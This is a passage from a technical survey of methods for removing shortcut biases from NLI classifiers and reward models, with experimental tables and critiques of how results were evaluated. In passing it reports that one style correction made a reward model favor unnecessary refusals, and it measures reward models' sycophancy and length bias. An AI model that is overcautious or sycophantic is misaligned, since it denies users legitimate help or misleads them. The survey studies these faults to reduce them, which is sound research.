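After ordinary training, BERT followed the targeted cue in 85% to 99% of the examples that contained it. Reweighting and product of experts lowered this to about 50%, the rate for a model that ignores the cue, so the debiased models would have passed a test for the targeted bias. The table shows, in percentages, how often the models followed the hidden cue and how accurate they were on examples with neither cue.

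| Task | Hidden cue: ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: best debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Sum of numbers | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Factorization | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
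| Logical operators | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Commonsense pronouns | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 51.1 |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Where BERT could not do the task, as in Factorization, its answers came to depend almost entirely on that cue. Confidence regularization increased reliance in three tasks and reduced it in the other three.

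These figures can rise even if the model has not learned the hidden cue any more strongly. When the two cues disagree, an ordinary model often follows the targeted one. Once that cue loses its influence, the hidden one determines more answers. Either way, when a reward model stops favoring length, formatting may determine more of its close decisions.

In a second experiment, the only cue was the targeted one. Reweighting improved accuracy on Greater number from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on Factorization and the pronoun task stayed near chance, so removing the shortcut helped only where the model could learn the task.

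When Ravichander and colleagues corrupted more of the labels in the synonym task, models trained with reweighting and product of experts relied more on the hidden cue. Preference labels are noisier than NLI labels, so the same could happen with preference data. But the study's datasets are artificial and contain only two cues, which are unrelated by design. In preference data, surface features often occur together, so it is harder to predict how correcting for one will affect the others.

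### How evaluation flattered the methods

Researchers often tuned debiasing methods on the same challenge sets they used to report success, as Clark and colleagues did with learned-mixin's penalty. Liu and colleagues found that for an ordinary BERT, choosing settings on each test's own development data instead of MultiNLI's raised accuracy by 2.5 points on one dataset and by 1.2 points or less on six others. Methods with an adjustable debiasing strength can gain more from such tuning, because the strength directly controls the trade-off between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the challenge set.

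Results also varied greatly from run to run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as the pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

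Mendelson and Belinkov saw similar variation over five runs. On non-entailed overlap examples from HANS, ordinary BERT averaged 38.9% (standard deviation 18.8 points) and confidence regularization averaged 53.2% (standard deviation 14.2 points). Chance could easily explain this 14.3-point difference, since its standard error is about 10.5 points. The best version of debiased focal loss averaged 75.3%, a gain too large to attribute easily to chance.

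An overall score can hide a loss on one label behind a gain on another. In the experiments by Rajaee and colleagues, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS examples from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it on entailed ones from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose by only 3 points, though a paper that reported only the non-entailed half would have shown a gain of 33. Much of the change came from the model answering "entailment" less often.

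The most extreme case comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. The VQA-CP benchmark gives each type of question different common answers in training and testing, so a method can score well by avoiding whatever answer was common in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that most published methods relied on knowing how the benchmark was built, and that researchers also used its test set to choose models. On some types of question, a method that answered at random beat the best published results.

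Reward-model research has a comparable problem with averages over prompts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a length correction by Huang and colleagues that estimates the trend between length and score and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval responses, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most recent of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before the correction. Choosing the best of several answers depends on comparisons within a prompt, so the overall correlation was misleading.

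### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

If a bias is easy to read from a model's representations, developers can try to remove it there. *One Bias After Another*, from March 2026, does this for trained reward models and calls the method mechanistic reward shaping. The researchers write pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as a plain answer and the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure". They average the model's final-layer activations for each kind of response and take the difference, scaled to length one, as the probe direction p. They then remove that direction from the activation h of any new response:

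h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the correction removes the activations' entire component along p. If the final score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, the correction subtracts α(p · h)(w · p) from it. This amount is proportional to how strongly the probe detects the feature, and is zero if the score didn't depend on that direction.

The method worked well for simple features. One recent eight-billion-parameter reward model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one in 81.2% of mathematics problems when the correct solution was concise, but in only 56.2% when it was verbose. Removing the length direction raised accuracy on verbose solutions to 75.5% and barely changed accuracy on concise ones. An older model had the opposite fault, choosing correct solutions 83.7% of the time when they were verbose but only 49.5% when they were concise. After the correction both figures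 were about 46%, so its higher accuracy on verbose solutions had come from a preference for length.

Hedging a correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The uncertainty probe removed nearly all of this penalty. A probe for an answer's position in a list reduced position bias in some models but not others.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% with the length, position and uncertainty probes combined. The paper's formal test treats any loss under five points as acceptable, which is generous, but the measured loss was under one point.

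The same treatment worked poorly on sycophancy. The researchers measured how often the reward model preferred a response that agreed with a user's suggested answer. On questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly, they still favored a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. For one model, the probe cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on a set of reasoning questions. But on questions that the model got wrong on its own, agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For another model, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics questions. A direction for "agrees with the user" doesn't separate good reasons for agreeing from bad ones, so subtracting it removes justified agreement along with sycophancy.

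The paper also reports a bias towards particular writing styles. The researchers calculated how much more probable each response was under one language model than under others, and measured how this correlated with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They argue that a single linear correction cannot remove this bias, because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt.

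### Does removing one reward-model bias change another?

Few studies directly test whether the gains reach beyond the targeted bias. Lamparth and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *One Bias After Another*, surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough about other features to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Twelve used the corrected reward to train a model or select responses and found an improvement, but they did not track a stated list of other biases.

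The team then ran such a test. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. As the penalty increased from 0 to 8:

- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The confidence that the policy stated in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.
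- Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change.
- Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change.

Stated confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for when the reward no longer favors one feature and training pushes the policy towards another. Their experiment is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it. Caveats take up words, so a length penalty discourages them directly, even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. Shorter answers may also leave out useful reasoning. The team also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward, which is cruder than retraining the reward model.

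Wang and colleagues' correction for elaborate style, which also made their reward model more favorable to unnecessary refusals, is another example.

Such side effects are most likely where two features tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic answers to such posts, although sycophancy did not measurably increase in the training experiment.

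## Can a bias be removed when nobody has named it?

The methods described so far need a bias-only model, which developers can build only if they know what the bias is. A new dataset may contain cues that nobody has looked for. From 2020, several groups tried to remove biases without this knowledge. Most of their methods assume that whatever a weak or briefly trained model learns first is a shortcut, so they give less weight in training to examples that such a model already gets right. On NLI challenge sets, this worked about as well as specifying the bias in advance. The assumption is less reliable for preference data, where a weak model may get a pair wrong because the label is wrong.

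### A model trained in a hurry

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) first tested the presumption on an artificial cue. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI examples. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of these, depending on the version of the data. BERT learned the cue before it learned the task. Early in training, its accuracy rose to 100% on test examples where the number matched the correct label and fell almost to zero where it didn't.

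Their method, self-debiasing, has three steps:

1. Train a "shallow" model, which is a copy of the main model, on 2,000 random MultiNLI examples for three epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run it on the remaining training examples and record the probability it gives to each correct label. A value near 1 marks a suspect, and a value near 0 marks a likely exception to the shortcut.
3. Train the main model with reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization, using these probabilities in place of a bias-only model's.

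The shallow model has to be confident as well as biased. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of only about 0.4, so the method would have given most examples similar weights. Training for several epochs on a smaller sample fixed this. Utama and colleagues looked for settings where the shallow model got 60% to 70% of unseen examples right and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Unlike many researchers in this field, they did not use the challenge sets to choose these settings. But a model that is nearly certain of most of its predictions and wrong about a third of the time is badly calibrated, and Xiong and colleagues later found that poor calibration can harm debiasing.

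Because a shallow model may pick up several cues at once, it also discounts more of the data. Annealing is meant to limit the damage by flattening the shallow model's probabilities b_k as training proceeds:

b_k′ = b_k^α / Σ_j b_j^α

Here α falls steadily from 1 to 0.8. If the shallow model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the other two, the 0.9 shrinks to 0.83 when α reaches 0.8, and the example's weight under reweighting rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

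The table compares self-debiasing with the same losses when a bias-only model targets word overlap. Figures are accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Source of the bias estimate | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 61.5 | 84.5 |
| Reweighting | Word overlap | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Reweighting | Shallow model | 68.6 | 81.4 |
| Reweighting | Shallow model, annealed | 69.7 | 82.3 |
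| Product of experts | Word overlap | 67.9 | 82.9 |
| Product of experts | Shallow model | 68.5 | 80.7 |
| Product of experts | Shallow model, annealed | 66.8 | 81.9 |
| Confidence regularization | Word overlap | 69.1 | 84.5 |
| Confidence regularization | Shallow model | 67.7 | 83.9 |
| Confidence regularization | Shallow model, annealed | 67.1 | 84.3 |

Reweighting with the shallow model raised HANS accuracy by 7.1 points, almost as much as when the bias was named, but it lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.0 when the bias was named. Annealing recovered about one of those 3.1 points. The loss was larger on Quora Question Pairs. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for non-duplicates in the PAWS challenge set rose from 17.6 to 69.9, while the score for ordinary Quora duplicates fell from 87.9 to 75.7.

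Annealing can also undo the debiasing. When Utama and colleagues lowered α to zero on the Quora data, which gives all examples equal weight again, the PAWS scores returned to their original level. The main model could still learn the shortcut late in training.

### Results on other datasets

A method that doesn't target a single cue might produce broader gains than word-overlap debiasing did. Utama and colleagues tested this by training on MultiNLI with confidence regularization and measuring accuracy on four other inference datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

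| Test data | No debiasing | Debiased for word overlap | Self-debiased | Self-debiased, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| RTE | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

The model debiased for word overlap got worse on RTE and the GLUE diagnostic set, while the self-debiased model improved on all four datasets, by about 1.1 points on average. SICK accounts for 70% of that gain. Without SICK, the average gain is 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the model debiased for word overlap. These results suggest that self-debiasing did not hurt performance on other datasets, but they are weak evidence that it improves performance in general.

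### Other ways to pick suspects

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limited the weak model's size and gave it all the data. Their model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and reached 67% accuracy on MultiNLI. It learned the two best-known cues, negation and word overlap, without anyone pointing them out. In 43% of the 1,000 confident training errors they examined, it predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it predicted entailment for a pair with at least five words in common.

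A weak model that is too large can hurt the main model. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS examples but only 3% on entailed ones, and 28% on MultiNLI, which is below chance. This weak model had learned much of the real task, and product of experts discounted that along with the bias.

Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, use the main model's own losses to find the suspects. A small network gives each example a weight g. They train this network to make the weighted loss as large as possible, and the main model to make it as small as possible:

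min over the main model, max over g, of Σ g(x, y) × loss(x, y)

The weights therefore shift towards the examples the main model currently gets wrong. The main model first trains normally for three epochs, so that it learns the shortcuts and has high losses on the exceptions to them.

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee et al., 2023) trains a separate small classifier for each label, such as one that decides between "contradiction" and "not contradiction". In a three-way classifier, the probabilities must add up to one, so a sentence pair with no negation and little overlap can get a high probability of "neutral" by elimination, even if it contains no cue for that label. This refinement offers little to reward modeling, because a preference pair has only two outcomes.

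| Method | Suspects | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues, annealed reweighting | Examples a hurried model gets right | 69.7 | 82.3 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product of experts plus ordinary loss | Examples a small model gets right | 67.9 | 83.3 |
| Korakakis and Vlachos | Examples with a low loss in the main model | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Examples that small single-label classifiers get right | 72.6 | 82.7 |

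Without debiasing, BERT scored about 62% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI in these studies. All four methods gained between 5 and 11 points on HANS and lost between 1 and 2 on MultiNLI.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead assumes that a shortcut's reliability varies between sets of data while the real task stays the same. Developers split the training data into "environments" and add a penalty that grows when rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in any one environment. The penalty discourages the model from relying on features whose link with the label changes between environments.

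Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on NLI. On a toy task, IRM scored 100% once the cue reversed, while ordinary training scored 0%. With BERT on SNLI, IRM raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 65.1% on examples where the hypothesis-only cue was misleading, and lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% where the cue was helpful and from 84.5% to 82.6% where there was no clear cue. On HANS, IRM did worse than ordinary training. The researchers used a bias-only model to create the environments, so they still had to name the bias. Preference data often come with natural groupings, such as annotators or countries, which developers could use as environments without naming a bias.

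### Easy because clear

An example may be easy for a weak model because the answer is plain. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) checked whether BERT relies on the same evidence as the weak model when both are right. They deleted one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label fell. They counted an example as handled differently if different words mattered to the two models. Two people also judged 1,000 cases, and their verdicts closely matched the automatic measure.

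On MultiNLI, BERT handled 32% of these easy examples differently from the weak model, whether that model was TinyBERT or a hypothesis-only classifier. On a fact-verification dataset, the share was about a third with a claim-only classifier and nearly half with TinyBERT. In one example, the weak model relied mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in both sentences. Amirkhani and Pilehvar argue that discounting such examples wastes data, although they acknowledge that BERT might have been using a different shortcut.

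The methods can also miss a bias that models learn slowly. A phrase that occurs in one example in a thousand will appear about twice in a sample of 2,000, which is too rare for a shallow model to learn, but about 390 times in the full MultiNLI training set. Reward models probably learn a length bias quickly and sycophancy more slowly, because sycophancy requires comparing the response with an opinion in the prompt. Discounting only the quick cues could make the slow ones more influential, as happened with the hidden cues in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments.

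### Hard preference pairs

For a shallow model to be useful on preference data, the pairs it gets wrong should mostly be exceptions to a shortcut. Some are exceptions. For example, Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorize pairs in which the longer response lost. But others are hard because the responses are almost equally good or the annotator made a mistake.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. The average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses was close to zero for many pairs, which suggests a weak preference. For others it was negative, even though the models had trained on those pairs, and the paper treats these as possible labeling errors. A correctly labeled pair that is an exception to a strong shortcut could also produce a negative gap.

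Discounting easy pairs would give such errors more influence. In the earlier example with 10% of pairs mislabeled, reweighting with a calibrated length-only model raised the mislabeled pairs' share of the total weight to about 17%. A shallow model that is right just as often, but always assigns a probability of 0.95 to the response it ranks higher, would raise it to 27%. Pairs whose labels contradict this model would also have almost seven times the total weight of pairs whose labels agree with it, so the reward model would learn to reverse the shallow model's preferences, including the sound ones.

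The NLI rule for choosing a shallow model doesn't carry over to preference data either. A model that gets 60% to 70% of MultiNLI right is far below BERT's 84.5%. On preference data, the same accuracy may be close to the best any model can do, because annotators disagree so often.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how useful hard pairs are. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the starting model was. For each of 300 held-out pairs, the researchers recorded the training step after which the gap in implicit reward between the two responses stayed above a threshold. Models learned the pairs in a very consistent order across 40 runs with four models and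 different training samples.

Preference pairs therefore have a stable order of difficulty, as self-debiasing requires, but Gao and colleagues found that training on the hard pairs made policies worse. They measured difficulty by training on half the data and computing the loss on the other half. For all four models and both datasets, policies trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs did better than those trained on all of them. Self-debiasing would have given the most weight to the hard pairs they removed.

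Mislabeling does not seem to be the main reason, since reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, carefully curated dataset did not improve the results. The team suggests that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support of this, the share of the data that was best to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

*RLTHF* (2025) reports the opposite result for reversing labels. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, two well-known datasets. DPO worked better with the reversed labels on both. These datasets are probably noisier than the curated one, and a smaller share of labels was reversed, so both results could be right. How likely a hard pair is to be mislabeled seems to depend on the dataset.

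Neither study rules out shortcuts. If a reward model scores the rejected response higher because it is longer, reversing the label removes an example that contradicts the length shortcut. Gao and colleagues also used a reward model to evaluate the policies, and it may have favored the same surface features that made some pairs easy. Their results are a reason not to give hard pairs extra weight by default, but they don't show that training on easy pairs makes a model rely on the right features.

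### Separating the biased part of a response

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which a method can provably separate the biased features of a response from the rest. They assume that hidden factors, such as tone, accuracy and length, determine the text of a prompt and response. Some of these factors are spurious, and they aim to recover the others and train the reward model on those alone.

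One theorem covers the case where developers can measure a stand-in for the bias, such as length or the presence of a phrase. It assumes that the text determines the hidden factors exactly, and that changing the stand-in noticeably changes the distribution of every spurious factor. Developers can then recover the factors that are statistically independent of the stand-in, up to a reversible change of coordinates. But the theorem defines "spurious" as "dependent on the stand-in", so if the stand-in is length and longer answers tend to be more informative, the method discards informativeness.

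The other theorem needs no stand-in, only several annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, with enough variety in the weights. If one annotator relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, the method can identify factors 3 and 4 as shared. These are the unbiased factors only under two further conditions:

- Every annotator cares about every legitimate factor.
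- No spurious factor influences all the annotators.

The first condition is doubtful because annotators often disagree about what makes a good answer. The second is hard to accept for length or formatting, which may sway nearly everyone to some degree. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor shared by all annotators would look the same as a legitimate one.

The experiments cover only the case with a stand-in for the bias, so the researchers had already named it. In one experiment, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into training responses so that it usually accompanied the correct answer, then varied how often it did so in the test data. The lowest accuracy across these test settings was 63% for their method and 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another experiment, product reviews that mentioned color were positive and those that mentioned size were negative. The lowest accuracies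 there were 60% for their method and 31% for the ordinary model.

Chance is about 50% in both, so the debiased models were stable but not very accurate. In the review experiment, a reward model trained on all the recovered factors, including the spurious ones, still scored 55%. Most of the improvement in worst-case accuracy therefore came from the new representation rather than from discarding the spurious factors, although discarding them greatly reduced a separate measure of bias. The system was built on BERT and GPT-2 and was not tested on a modern reward model.

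### Finding the bias first

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach and has a language model name the biases. This "explainer" reads a prompt and two responses scored by a reward model, then describes behaviors that might explain why one response scored higher. The researchers test each description by having another language model edit both responses. Adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score. They then train the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass both tests.

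For the reward model FsfairX, this training raised the pass rate of a four-billion-parameter explainer from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. About half of the descriptions still failed, so the editing test is still needed.

From 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the team identified six suspected biases:

- padding the answer with repetition
- formal or prestigious wording
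- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

To correct them, the researchers took ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o add one of these behaviors to the rejected response without improving its substance. They filtered the resulting pairs and fine-tuned the reward models on them with the usual loss. They fine-tuned a control group of models on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy in percent. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test for bias, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

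| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX, ordinary extra data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX, targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary extra data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
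| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B, original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B, ordinary extra data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B, targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary extra data, the control, produced 60% to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. Targeted pairs added another 2.5 to 3 points for the two older reward models and 0.4 for the newest. On JudgeBiasBench, their advantage was larger for the older models, at 4 to 5 points. General ability changed little. On RewardHackBench's style category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary data for any of the three models, even though several of the six behaviors concern style.

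People or models still have to decide which of the discovered behaviors are faults. He et al. used a language model to help filter the candidates, and the resulting list includes both sounding decisive and stating uncertainty, though a precise statement of uncertainty is often useful to the reader. They added these behaviors only to rejected responses, so a reward model could lower its training loss by penalizing them everywhere, which would replace one bias with its opposite.

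## Do counterfactual examples teach the right features?

RewardExplainer's targeted pairs are one of several methods that change the training data but not the loss. Developers take an existing example, change one thing in it, and add the changed copy with the correct new label, which may be the same as the original. Crowd workers first did this by hand for NLI, with mixed results. For preference data, developers use language models to change the examples, or they reshuffle existing responses.

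### Editing an example until its label flips

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to edit existing SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Training data with such edits added is called counterfactually augmented data.

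For example, the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" contradicts "The man has no glasses." One worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails. Another edit, "The man wears bifocals", is neutral. Since almost everything else stays the same, the model should learn that the changed words matter and the rest do not.

Workers also edited premises while keeping the hypothesis fixed. For example, a premise describing a girl who has a tennis ball in her left pocket entails the hypothesis "A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket." Deleting "in her left pocket" from the premise changes the label to neutral. The same hypothesis then appears with different labels, so a model can't get both pairs right from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, but 44.0% after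 training on 8,300 examples, most of them edited.

Workers wrote four edited versions of each original pair, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. After other workers checked the labels, the training set had about 1,700 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
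| 1,700 ordinary pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, mostly edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

With the same amount of data, training on edited pairs raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on SNLI by about 4 points. But the edited test pairs came from the same procedure as the edited training pairs, so a model trained on edits has an advantage on them.

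Kaushik and colleagues found better evidence with movie reviews, where workers rewrote positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. They compared BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and edited reviews with BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews. Including edited reviews raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

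Edits of this kind can also serve as test data. Gardner and colleagues (2020) built what they called contrast sets by having NLP researchers make small changes to test examples, to see whether a model's answers change when they should. For most datasets, the researchers needed one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. A contrast set that covers only a few features can still be a useful test of those features, but training data with the same gaps can change what the model learns.

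### No advantage over ordinary data

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested how well models trained on the edited inference data perform on another dataset. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone, then measured accuracy on MultiNLI.

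Training on the edited data worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from more text. Edited pairs repeat much of their wording, so the edited training set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of equal size.

On one test, the model trained with edits did worse than both other models, including the one trained on the originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged.

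Editing old examples doesn't save much time either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that writing a new one takes about as long. They still recommend using edited examples in test sets.

### Why edits can hide useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute these results to the words that workers leave unchanged when they edit an example. Their example has the premise "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." A worker can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears in both the original entailment and the edited contradiction, so it looks irrelevant to the label. A model that learns to ignore it will miss the contradiction when another worker changes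 "two" to "three".

A linear model makes the argument precise. The label y is 1 or −1. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious features, whose relation to it may change at test time:

robust features = yμ_r + noise

spurious features = yμ_s + noise

Ordinary least-squares regression gives weight to both robust and spurious features, since nothing in the data distinguishes them. A perfect edit shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, to values typical of the other label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each spurious value then occurs equally often with both labels, so the weights on the spurious features fall to zero. But the same happens to any robust feature that the editors don't change.

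Edits can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose the noise has unit variance, μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, and the edited features account for a share a of the squared length of μ_r. On test data where the spurious features are random, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's output is

1/6 after ordinary training, and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) after training with edits

The edits hurt when a, the share of the robust signal they cover, is below one half. At 30%, for example, the error rises from 0.17 to 0.27. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their definitions lead to one half. The qualitative conclusion is the same with either threshold.

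To test the idea on real text, they sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table's columns show percent accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
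|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words or on insertions helped with the same type of edit and usually hurt on others. The largest loss was 14 points on negation, after training on insertions. Training on phrase replacement, a broad category that overlaps with the others, caused smaller losses.

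The pattern did not hold on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, where training with word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, so the model still had plenty of ordinary examples from which to learn other features.

With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the researchers added more types of edit. But beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data did better than edited data, apparently because further edits repeated the same features while further ordinary examples added new ones.

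Editing also introduced artifacts. In the example of the man with glasses, removing "no" turned a contradiction into an entailment. Workers often inserted "no" to make the opposite change, so hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. On MultiNLI examples where a negated hypothesis was not a contradiction, models trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. The link between high word overlap and entailment was also stronger in the edited data.

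One remedy is to allow larger changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite movie reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data than people's minimal edits.

### Edits that should change a preference and edits that should not

In preference data, each label compares two responses. If someone inserts a factual error into a good answer, the original should beat the edited version. Reformatting the answer as a numbered list with the same content should usually not change how it ranks against other answers.

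Joshi and He point out that edits that change the label teach a model to notice differences that matter, while edits that preserve the label teach it to ignore differences that don't. A reward model that favors length or formatting needs label-preserving edits, but whoever makes them must first decide which features don't matter. RM-Bench uses both kinds of edit for testing. It includes answers with inserted errors and versions of each answer in several styles.

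### Adding a bias to the rejected response

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edits that preserve the label. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To create test pairs, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

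The study measures skew, which is how often a reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and miscalibration, which is how often the model's choice differs from that of the majority of the human judges. This meaning of miscalibration is different from the calibration of probabilities discussed earlier. The four reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, because people liked lists too.

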